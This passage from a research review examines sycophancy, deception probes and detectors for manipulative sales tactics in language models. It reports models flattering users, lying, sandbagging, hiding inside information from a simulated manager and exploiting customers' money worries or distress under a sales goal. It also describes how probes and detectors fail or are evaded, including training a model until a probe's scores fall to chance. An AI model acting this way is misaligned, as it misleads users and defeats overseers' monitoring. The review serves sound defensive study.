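GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on six of these eight measures, so the improvement went beyond simple factual agreement. But GPT-5 still validated users far more often than people did, and it was more likely than GPT-4o to accept a user's framing in the two settings where doing so is riskiest. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the training against sycophancy had.

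Accepting the user's framing may also have a different cause from validation and indirectness. In three preference-training datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were more often validating than the rejected ones (38% versus 33%) and more often indirect (58% versus 54%), but no more likely to accept the user's framing (18% versus 19%). Training for approval could therefore explain validation and indirectness without explaining why models accept the user's framing, and better ratings might not change that behaviour.

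### Training against one behaviour at a time

Cheng and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether training against one behaviour reduces others. They trained four copies of a small Llama model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Three copies each learned to match people on one behaviour (validation, indirectness or acceptance of framing), and the fourth learned to match them on all three. The table shows their scores on posts whose writers were at fault, where 0 means that the model behaves like people.

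| Behaviour in the training | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Validation | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Indirectness | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Framing | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| All three | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Training against validation more than halved the score for indirectness and cut the score for framing by about a third. Training against indirectness halved the score for framing. Training against framing failed to reduce even framing itself. The first row covers all 2,000 posts and the other rows cover only 382 that the researchers kept out of training, but this is unlikely to account for such large differences.

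This is good evidence that an improvement can spread from one behaviour to another, but weaker evidence that it can spread across domains, because the test posts came from the same collection as some of the training posts. The improvement also did not spread to every behaviour. The copy trained against indirectness took both sides of a conflict in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the original model.

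A single change of tone might explain much of the improvement. *FIGS* (2026), a paper about measuring sycophancy without penalising empathy, criticises ELEPHANT's validation measure for flagging any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when the rest of the reply is correct and independent. In one *FIGS* experiment, replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave appropriate validation.

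Training the Llama copy against validation may have mainly made it curt. On general requests for advice, its validation score was −0.12, so it was less validating than people were. Curtness could lower its scores on several measures without improving its judgement. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model still comforts someone who has good reason to be upset.

### Newer models and the apps people use

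Older tests of sycophancy are becoming too easy for recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0% and 6.7% on tests that mostly measure open agreement. But on ELEPHANT posts whose writers were at fault, Haiku accepted the user's framing in five of ten cases. Ten posts are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that a near-perfect score on the older tests may not show how a model handles personal advice.

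Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a much larger test with 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. They compared the apps that the public uses with the APIs that developers and most researchers use to reach the same models. The table combines all four ELEPHANT behaviours.

| Product | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the API |
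|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These rates show that social sycophancy remains common in newer models, and that the same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. DeepSeek took both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43.0% in its app. The rates don't show whether ChatGPT has improved since GPT-5, because no human rate was subtracted from them.

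Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the apps caused these differences, though they suspect hidden instructions that make a chatbot warmer. Safeguards therefore also need to be tested for transfer from the API to the app. A company might reduce flattery in its model, confirm the result through the API and then undo part of that reduction with the app's system prompt.

### Substitution

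The clearest measured example of a subtler tactic replacing another comes from changing the prompt, not from training. Cheng and colleagues rewrote users' posts in the third person, so that the model no longer seemed to be judging the person it was talking to. On posts whose writers were at fault, GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.76 to 0.32 for validation and from 0.87 to 0.43 for indirectness, but rose from 0.34 to 0.41 for framing. Framing scores also rose in both Llama models they tested.

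The increases in framing were small compared with the other changes. If all three behaviours counted equally, these increases would cancel 8% to 15% of the improvement, depending on the model. But framing could deserve more weight, because a reader can discount a compliment more easily than an unquestioned assumption. It is also uncertain whether the model replaced one behaviour with another, since a post in the third person may read more like a neutral report. On general requests for advice, GPT-4o accepted the framing less often after the rewriting.

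The broader claim, that suppressing flattery drives it into ever subtler forms, is still a conjecture. The engineer Stefan Coetzee describes such a pattern in a log of several months' work with Claude. After he blocked stock phrases of praise and reassurance, he noticed Claude abandoning its answers when he corrected it, and after he wrote instructions against that, he noticed it accepting a false premise. But he had no comparison without the blocks, so Claude may have been doing both all along, and he may have noticed only once the compliments were gone. Claude also helped write the account.

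Coetzee proposes an experiment that would test for substitution. Researchers would suppress a model's flattering vocabulary, run the modified and unmodified models through the same conversations, and measure how often each gave in to pressure or accepted a planted false premise. If the modified model did so more often, these behaviours would have replaced the flattery. If the rates were the same, the filter would have removed the compliments and left the other problems unchanged.

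## Whether manipulative behaviours share an internal representation

If one internal signal drives both flattery and the acceptance of false premises, a safeguard that weakens that signal should reduce both. A filter that removes the model's compliments would do less, because it changes only what users see. If each behaviour has its own signal, a company needs several safeguards, even when the behaviours look similar to users.

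### Directions, probes and steering

A language model represents each token in a conversation as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 8,192 activations per token at each layer.

Suppose researchers record a model's activations during many honest replies and many lies about investments. They subtract the average for the honest replies from the average for the lies to get a difference-in-means direction. To score a new reply, they multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. A probe scores replies the same way, but researchers usually find its numbers by fitting them to labelled examples.

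An imaginary model with only two activations shows how a probe can work in one setting and fail in another. Suppose the first activation is higher when a reply contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give, and the second is higher when the reply is insistent. Honest replies about investments average (1, 1). Lies about investments average (3, 5), with a high second activation because they come with a hard sell. The probe's direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 4), so a reply's score is twice its first activation plus four times its second. The average honest reply scores 6 and the average lie scores 26, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 16.

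| Average reply | Activations | Score on the financial direction (cut-off 16) | Score on the pooled direction (cut-off 6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about investments | (1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Lie about investments | (3, 5) | 26 | 11 |
| Honest, about medicines | (1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Lie about medicines | (3, 4) | 22 | 10 |
| Honest correction of a mistaken user | (1, 3) | 14 | 5 |
| Sycophantic lie to a mistaken user | (3, 1) | 10 | 7 |

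The financial direction also works for lies about medicines, because they are worded insistently too. It fails on sycophantic lies because the honest replies, which correct the user, are worded more insistently than the lies. The honest replies therefore score higher, so the AUROC would be below 0.5.

Pooling the financial and sycophantic examples gives the direction (2, 1), which separates lies from honest replies in all three settings. The financial examples already contained the signal that the lies share, but in those examples alone, insistence was a stronger sign of lying.

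Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.99 between the financial and medical directions, and −0.32 between the financial and sycophantic ones.

Activation steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. Researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction while the model is writing, changing its activations, and see whether its replies change. Subtracting (2, 4) from the average financial lie gives (1, 1), the average honest reply. Subtracting it from the average sycophantic lie gives (1, −3), which is far from any honest reply in the table, so the effect on the model would be hard to predict.

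### Praise, agreement and opinion

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's wrong claim, such as "18 − 12 is 5". In genuine agreement, it repeats a correct one. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user before answering, whether or not the claim is right. They used nine sets of simple sums and factual claims, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody had stated an opinion.

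In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, while the middle layers seem to separate agreement with true claims from agreement with mistaken ones. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

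Steering a model with the direction for one behaviour changed that behaviour far more than it changed the other two. Across three models, the average change in the targeted behaviour was 7 to 37 times the largest change in either of the others.

The effects were much smaller on more realistic questions, such as one from a user who thinks there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. Before steering, Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, and the strongest suppression reduced this sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points. Genuine agreement fell by only 0.2 points, but from a starting level of just 5.8%. Relative to their starting levels, sycophantic agreement fell by about 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%. The suppression was still selective, but much less so than Vennemeyer and colleagues' ratio of 26 suggests.

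The separation of praise from agreement is also partly a result of the study's design. The researchers added their own generated praise before the answers, so the direction for praise may partly represent a gushing opening sentence. Even so, that direction had no measurable effect on agreement with misinformation. A safeguard that uses it to remove compliments could leave the model just as likely to confirm a patient's mistake. Cheng and colleagues found that training against validation also reduced other behaviours, which is compatible with this result because retraining can change many directions at once.

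Sycophantic agreement may have more than one internal representation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two ways a model gives in to a user who pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model withdraws a correct answer. In opinion sycophancy, it abandons a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one form, or on a mixture of both, and tested on each.

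| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe for either opinion or factual sycophancy detected the other form nearly as well, but in Llama the probe lost much of its accuracy on the other form. Steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, steering along either direction could reduce or increase both forms, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion direction moved the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points, compared with only 19 for the factual direction.

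Baez and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama as far as possible without making too many replies unclassifiable. A single direction built from both forms reduced opinion sycophancy to 14% and factual sycophancy to 11%. Using the two directions separately reduced them to 7% and 9%, respectively.

Whether two behaviours share a representation can therefore depend on the model. A company that tested only Gemma would conclude that one safeguard covers both forms, and that conclusion could be badly wrong for its next model. The study tested only one model from each family, and the models were of different sizes, so it can't show why they differ.

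### Probes for lying on new subjects

If a model represents falsehood in much the same way whatever the subject, a lie detector built for finance has a good chance of working in medicine. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the most careful study of this question, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and descriptions of ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. This is real transfer, because a statement about Frodo's ring has little in common with one about the boiling point of water, but the result concerns false statements rather than lies told to someone.

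Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reached a similar result with a different method. They had the model process the same factual statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true.

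Across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token, the pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance and the set of facts for only 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. Someone building a deception probe should therefore spend more effort on describing the deception than on collecting facts from many fields.

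In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a small model answered questions about geography, science and history either honestly or with a lie. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and every lie followed the same prompt proposing a game of fiction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the fiction prompt would also have scored 1.000, so the result does not establish that the probe detected lying.

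Nyoma acknowledges this problem. The abstract also reports an average of 0.821 when both the model and the way of eliciting lies changed. This result is less impressive but more informative, because the shared prompt can't explain it.

### Probes for lying of a new kind

Ying and colleagues' probes did much worse when the kind of lie changed. In one test, the researchers had a user claim expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and give a preferred answer to a science question. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In another test, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55 on both tests, barely above chance.

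Part of this failure may come from the definitions. A model that defers to a mathematician's wrong answer may have treated the doctorate as evidence. If so, its reply is mistaken but not a lie. Calling a true statement a lie is even stranger, and no reasonable detector of falsehood should flag a true statement.

But a probe trained on all the types together worked on every one, including the two difficult ones. As in the example with two activations, a common direction existed, and training on narrower data had failed to find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised directions coexist.

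The researchers also found that an adjusted cosine similarity between two probes, which gives more weight to the directions in which the test activations vary most, explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A company still needs to do testing, because comparing a financial probe with a medical one requires labelled medical examples to train the medical probe.

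Sycophantic lies were easier to detect in the models before they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on four of the types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. So chat training seems to separate this kind of lie from the others. Preference training is a plausible reason, but it is only part of chat training.

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much specialised probes could improve on a standard one. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, the standard probe had an average score of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small separate sample, raised the average by 0.032. They also had a collection of probes aimed at types of deception such as evasion and concealment, and choosing the best of these for each set raised the average by 0.108. The largest gain was on replies in which a role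 put the model under pressure to lie, where the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each winning probe by its performance on the same data used to score it. They therefore also created test sets for 16 known types of deception. The probe matched to each type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about three expected by chance. Probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies gave very similar scores, so these types evidently have something in common.

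*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes for the Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.982 on the kind of lie they were trained on. But in the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on simple instructed lies scored 0.147 on replies that contradicted the model's beliefs. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.774 on the simple lies and 0.222 on those replies. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new kind of lie didn't help on average.

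The probe's score of 0.147 shows that its direction carried information about the new lies but pointed the wrong way, since reversing its outputs would give 0.853. Nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of those lies, and using it unreversed would be worse than having no probe, because it gives honest replies higher scores than lies.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found the same unevenness in a Mistral model. Its basic probe scored up to 0.84 when the model was told to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, but only 0.13 or 0.14 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, possibly because such a denial resembles an ordinary, responsible refusal. More complex probes did no better overall.

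Probes trained within each of the four tests scored between 0.75 and 1.00. These probes used activations from a follow-up question asking whether the last reply had been deceptive, so the scores may overstate how well a probe could have detected the lie while the model was writing it.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives the clearest real case of the two-activation example. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama's role-playing lies and tested it on three other kinds. It scored 0.874 when a simulated trader had to say whether it had used inside information, 0.706 on the trader's reports, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). Restricting the probe to a handful of the main patterns of variation in the role-playing activations raised its score to 0.929 on the trader's reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

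Those figures again depend on having labelled examples of the new lies to guide the choice of patterns. When another AI model chose patterns that seemed likely to generalise, using only descriptions of the role-playing data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. So a shared signal can exist but be hard to find without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

### A change of style

A change in wording can make a probe fail even when the kind of lie stays the same. Kumar told the Gemma models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child. The average probe AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Detection was probably worse in the larger model because it follows style instructions more faithfully.

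The large model's probe recovered after four of the styles were added to its training data, averaging 0.983 on the four styles still left out. Most of this recovery came with a change of layer. Probes trained without the extra styles averaged 0.485 on the same four styles at the old layer and 0.921 at the new one. The added styles may have contributed to that gain too, because Kumar chose the new layer during the augmented training.

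Tone matters as much as subject for a commercial safeguard. A bank's assistant might be formal and a companion app playful, and either company can change the tone with one line in a system prompt.

### Is the kind of lie what matters?

These results suggest that a probe is more likely to keep working when the subject changes than when the kind of deception changes. However, several of the studies test only one of these changes, and two contain exceptions.

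*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the better exception. Some prompts instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, while others gave it only an incentive to do so, such as a situation in which the truth would be inconvenient. Probes trained on the uninstructed deception scored 0.999 on the instructed kind. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on the uninstructed kind, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed deception.

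This is encouraging because most experiments use instructed lies, while most users will encounter uninstructed ones. But transfer was much worse when a probe had to classify replies as honest, fabrications or omissions. After training on instructed deception, it correctly labelled only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it almost never mislabelled an honest reply. The study covers only one model, and another AI wrote the scenarios.

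| Study | New subject, same kind of deception | New kind of deception | Fits the distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Similar structure in sums, geography and translation | Praise and agreement have separate directions | Yes |
| Baez and colleagues | No test | 0.87–0.91 in Gemma, 0.61–0.70 in Llama | Only in Llama |
| Ying and colleagues | Good across five types of truth | About 0.55 on sycophantic and inverted lies | Yes |
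| Natarajan and colleagues | The facts explain 2.5% of variation | The best probe depends on the kind | Yes, indirectly |
| Kumar | No test | 0.147–0.774 in the largest model | The second half does |
| Moustafa and colleagues | No test | 0.13–0.84 for the basic probe | The second half does |
| Yoo and Skapars | No separate test | 0.606–0.874 | Unclear, because the subject changed too |
| Luikham | No test | 0.918–0.999 between instructed and uninstructed | No, except for telling fabrication from omission |
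| Nyoma | 1.000 with a shared prompt | 0.821 with a new format and a new model | Too weak to say |

Transfer between kinds of deception is usually poor, but Gemma's two forms of sycophancy and Luikham's two settings are exceptions. "Kind" can refer to the reason for a lie, the instruction behind it or the way it misleads, and a probe might handle a change in one of these but not another.

The evidence that probes for lying transfer between subjects is weaker than it appears, because it comes from facts with a clear answer, such as capitals, chemical symbols and sums. None of these studies trained a probe on lies to investors and tested it on lies to patients. The vocabulary, the system prompt and the model's safety training could all differ between those two settings.

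These studies also cover only part of manipulation. Luikham included omissions and planned to study technically true statements that mislead, but had difficulty getting the model to produce them unprompted. None of the studies tested whether a probe for lying or sycophancy would respond to a guilt trip or a false deadline. Researchers could check this by having one model use each of the four main tactics in finance, medicine and politics, then training a probe on one of the twelve combinations and testing it on the other eleven. Comparing its scores for the same tactic in other subjects with its scores for other tactics in the same subject would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the tactic.

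### Detecting is not causing

A direction inside a model can track lying without helping to produce it, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but pushing the needle down doesn't slow the car.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. Nothing in the machine chose the denial because it would mislead anyone, even though the output looks deceitful. A detector that could see both coins would identify these cases perfectly without finding a deceptive mechanism.

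Kumar's probes may be doing something similar. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had instructions to lie but answered correctly anyway. The probes scored these as highly as the successful lies, so they were evidently detecting the instruction, or some intention that came from it, rather than whether the user received a false answer. Such a probe could help spot a system prompt like the bank's, but it might miss flattery that comes from training and needs no instruction.

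False alarms can have the same origin. When Natarajan and colleagues gave a model the role of a Boeing spokesperson protecting the company's reputation, their standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. They suggest the probe was reacting to the conflict between telling the truth and playing the role.

Steering provides better evidence about causes, because it changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone. In the studies of sycophancy, it changed behaviour in the expected direction. For lying, the results are mixed:

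- Ying and colleagues found that the direction that detected every kind of lie slightly reduced a smaller Llama model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while most of the specialised directions slightly increased it. The average increase was only about 5% in the odds. The test used ordinary factual questions, so it doesn't show how the general direction would affect a model under pressure to lie.
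- Nyoma added the lie direction to eight honest answers and got incoherent text instead of lies. Subtracting it from eight lies never produced the truth.
- Luikham had more success. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97% of uninstructed fabrications into honest replies, and the direction for uninstructed fabrication did so in 86%. But random directions did it in 35%, which means that simply disturbing the model accounts for a good part of the effect.

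In Luikham's study, probes detected deception best on the tokens of the reply, but the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for uninstructed deception scored only 0.604. Choosing the position with the strongest probe would therefore not have given the most effective steering direction.

Even successful steering doesn't show why the model deceives. To show that the prospect of misleading someone plays a part, researchers have to change that prospect and see whether the model's preferences change. Shkolnikov did this with simulated traders who had received a secret tip and whose manager asked whether they had. He measured how strongly two models favoured each answer before one of the answers was chosen at random. The preference for concealing the tip was higher when the manager didn't already know about it than when the manager did, by 33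 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points in Qwen 3.6 27B.

What the listener knew affected the preference, at least in these scenarios, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. With positively phrased questions, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. With negatively phrased ones, it was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

The experiment also shows that data for probes can be hard to label. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can give a false answer that it ranked below the true one. In a separate test, about one in five sampled answers was false when the settings allowed this. If researchers label these answers as lies, their probe will learn from some false answers that were selected by chance.

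In another comparison, giving the model a goal and a reason to conceal the tip had much less effect than also telling it how to mislead the manager, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The user is equally misled whether a tactic comes from training or from a system prompt. However, a company can delete a prompt in minutes, while changing a learned tactic would require retraining the model.

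These results suggest using different safeguards for monitoring and control. A probe trained on many kinds of lie could monitor conversations in several domains even if the direction it finds has no effect on the model's behaviour. Changing the behaviour may require a narrower direction and separate tests of its effects in each domain.

Training a model against the monitor could also falsely reassure the company while the model continues to deceive users. Kumar cites 2025 work by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model's outputs stayed deceptive.

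## Detecting tactics in conversation and warning users

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. A text detector needs only the conversation, so a regulator, a platform that hosts other firms' chatbots, or an extension in a customer's browser could use one with any model and warn the customer while she is still talking.

### Building a text detector

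Researchers first define each tactic in writing, and people label sample replies by those definitions. Engineers then either prompt a large language model to apply the definitions or fine-tune a smaller model on the labelled replies.

Akbulut and colleagues used a prompted model as a judge to count tactics in Gemini's replies. To check it, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, and others from experts and their own team, for 499 replies from 271 conversations, some of them simulated. On clear examples, the judge's answers matched those of outside experts 94.8% of the time. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 92.8%, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 93.8%.

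Akbulut and colleagues also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge matched human labels on only 57.3% of this set, with a precision of 69.9%. Experts then reviewed a small number of the hard cases. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with lay labellers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels reflect a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people's do. They may be right, but 0.15 is very little agreement, and borderline cases may have no settled answer for a judge to learn.

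These figures pool all eight tactics, so they don't show whether the judge is better at spotting guilt trips than false promises. The researchers also validated it only on conversations about public policy, and some of the definitions could cause errors in other domains. For example, a judge that literally applied the definition of creating doubt about the user's surroundings would flag a health chatbot for telling a patient that a newspaper's miracle cure doesn't work.

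This problem may arise even in public policy. In simulated conversations where the model's only goal was to help the user decide, the judge still flagged 1.9% of replies. This kind of doubt was more prominent among those flags than among the flags in conversations where the model had a persuasive goal. Some of those replies may have been manipulative, but others may have been fair warnings about a poor source.

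Longer lists of tactics can be even harder to apply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an attempt to label 100 replies using 17 tactics and five hidden incentives. Agreement between two of the researchers scored 0.35 to 0.49 on a similar scale, and a prompted model's agreement with them scored 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers gave up on detecting tactics from the text.

### Matched customers

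In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an assistant uses something a customer has disclosed about herself as a reason for her to take the option the company prefers. They got better agreement on this narrower question.

In one scenario, an airline customer asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and says money is extremely tight. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers then told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

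They repeated this procedure for 540 everyday decisions in 12 domains, including health, finance, housing and travel. For each decision, they found the option a model reliably preferred, then made the other option the company's goal. Fifteen models produced 619,600 replies.

Each customer's message also had a second version that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the customer said she was too anxious to think straight in one version and calm in the other. In another pair, the customer was either short of money or not worried about it. The other two pairs varied the customer's knowledge of the subject and whether they had someone to talk to. Comparing the versions helps distinguish a model that targets customers' weaknesses from one that simply repeats whatever they mention.

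To measure targeting, the researchers calculated how much the sales goal raised the rate of exploitation for the vulnerable customer, then subtracted the rise for her twin. Suppose the goal raises the rate from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money and from 1% to 9% for those who aren't. The rises are 18 and 8 percentage points, so the targeting effect is 10 percentage points.

Across the nine open models, the real effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. The effect for knowledge was −3.4, meaning the goal led models to exploit a customer's claim to know the subject more often than an admission that she didn't.

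Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries. GPT-6.1-sol was the clearest exception, promoting the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever its instructions. Safeguards other than a detector are therefore possible.

### Which changes the detector survived

The researchers fine-tuned small language models to distinguish pushes that exploited a customer's disclosure from ordinary sales talk. The training replies came from the nine open models when they had a goal and no instruction to hide it. The best detector read both the customer's message and the reply, and was right 83.0% of the time on test sets where guessing would score 50%. Large language models given the question without fine-tuning averaged at most 62%.

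Two other language models had labelled the training and test data. They were told which option the company wanted, and they examined each sentence separately. Their shared labels agreed with human labels at 0.89, but only on the 252 of 300 replies where two human annotators agreed. Jiang and colleagues also excluded from their test sets any reply on which the labelling models disagreed. The detector would probably be less accurate on a company's real conversations, which include such doubtful cases.

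The table shows the detector's AUROC when one condition changed. Each row has its own comparison because the amount of training data varied.

| What was new in the test | Score without the change | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| Family of models | 0.687 | 0.673 |
| Wording of the reply | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| Wording of the reply, with telltale phrases banned | 0.867 | 0.835 |
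| Wording of the customer's disclosure | 0.884 | 0.822 |
| Kind of vulnerability | 0.840 | 0.730 |

The first row is the most direct evidence so far that a safeguard aimed at a tactic can work in a domain it wasn't trained on. For example, a detector trained without any conversations about housing could be expected to perform almost as well on them as one that was trained on them.

But only the domain changed. The airline customer and the customer with a housing problem both said, "Money is extremely tight for me right now." In real use, a new domain brings new ways of describing money trouble, and rewording the disclosure alone lowered the detector's score by 6 points. A new domain also brings new vulnerabilities, such as a patient's fear of a diagnosis or an investor's shame over a loss, and an unfamiliar vulnerability lowered the score by 11 points.

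This is probably because models used a different tactic for each weakness. They offered distressed customers emotional relief, and told those short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. They used flattery and appeals to authority on customers who knew little, and told those with nobody to talk to that they could rely on the assistant. A detector trained on the first three tactics might not recognise the fourth. Similarly, probes usually work better on a new subject than on a new kind of lie.

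### What the detector relied on

A detector that looked only for phrases such as "given your situation" would be easy to evade. Simple programs that counted words and word pairs were fairly good at recognising exploitative pushes among all replies (AUROC 0.83 to 0.86), but worse at separating those pushes from ordinary sales talk (0.67 to 0.70). The fine-tuned detectors did much better at this second task. They lost only about 3 points when another model rewrote the replies without the most telling phrases, so they must have learned more than a list of words.

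Jiang and colleagues also reversed the customer's disclosure while keeping each reply the same. "Since money is tight, take the voucher" exploits a customer who is short of money, but makes no sense as a reply to one who isn't. Where the reversal changed the correct label, a detector that saw only the reply performed at chance, while one that had learned to compare both sides of the conversation was right 96.1% of the time. However, the researchers had trained the second detector on such reversed pairs, and the labelling models rated only 14.3% of the reversed conversations as natural.

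The detector did worst with vulnerable customers, the people it was meant to protect. On replies from the open models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at them, compared with 8% to 16% of those aimed at their twins. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a kind reply to someone in distress also mentions the distress. A comforting sentence may therefore share most of its words with an exploitative one.

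### Hidden goals

A regulator may also want to know whether the company told its assistant to push a product, since models sometimes do this unprompted. When the open models had an unconcealed goal, a detector could distinguish their promotion of a product from unprompted promotion with an AUROC of 0.949. When the company had told the assistant to conceal the goal, the AUROC fell to 0.612 for the open models and 0.533 for six commercial ones. Two human annotators correctly judged 56% and 66% of 50 concealed cases.

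Concealment hid the company's goal much better than it hid the exploitation. The detector for exploitative pushes scored between 0.865 and 0.906 across three styles of concealment, while the detector for company goals scored 0.883 on one style and 0.480 on another.

Training on concealed examples helped. A detector trained on a mixture of instructions, including some to conceal the goal, scored 0.843 on the commercial models. In a separate test on the open models, the researchers left one style of concealment out of the training but included others, and the detector scored about 0.80 on the missing style. This is much better than chance, but 14 to 20 points below a detector trained on that style.

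One conversation often contains too little evidence of a hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues could tell how the goal changed the reply because they had also asked the same model the same question without the goal. Klenk proposes a similar comparison for identifying manipulation, but someone who sees only the one reply can't make it.

Many conversations provide better evidence than one. The open models pushed the tested option in 13.9% of replies with no goal and 26.2% with a concealed one. An auditor who asked a typical assistant 200 questions would expect about 28 pushes if it had no goal and 52 if it had a concealed one. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even if the auditor can't tell which of the 52 pushes came from the company's instructions. To know that 28 is normal, the auditor would need to ask the same model the same questions without those instructions. Jiang and colleagues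 suggest a simpler solution, that platforms make companies register their assistants' commercial goals.

### Missing facts

Cherry-picking is even harder to detect, because the evidence of it may be outside the conversation. The true claim that more than 98% of people on the stroke drug had no serious bleeding was misleading only because bleeding was rarer on the placebo. If bleeding had been equally common in both groups, the same claim would have been fair reassurance. No amount of training would let a detector tell these cases apart from the words alone.

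The detector would need the trial results, a fund's full record, or the terms of the refund. Comparing many conversations could also help. If an assistant tells a thousand customers about a fund's good years and never mentions its bad years, the omission is unlikely to be an accident.

### False alarms

Balanced test sets make detectors look more useful than they would be in practice, because most real replies aren't exploitative. Jiang and colleagues also tested their detectors on a more realistic mixture, in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative. The better detector had a recall of 67.1% and a precision of 65.4%, so about a third of its flags were wrong.

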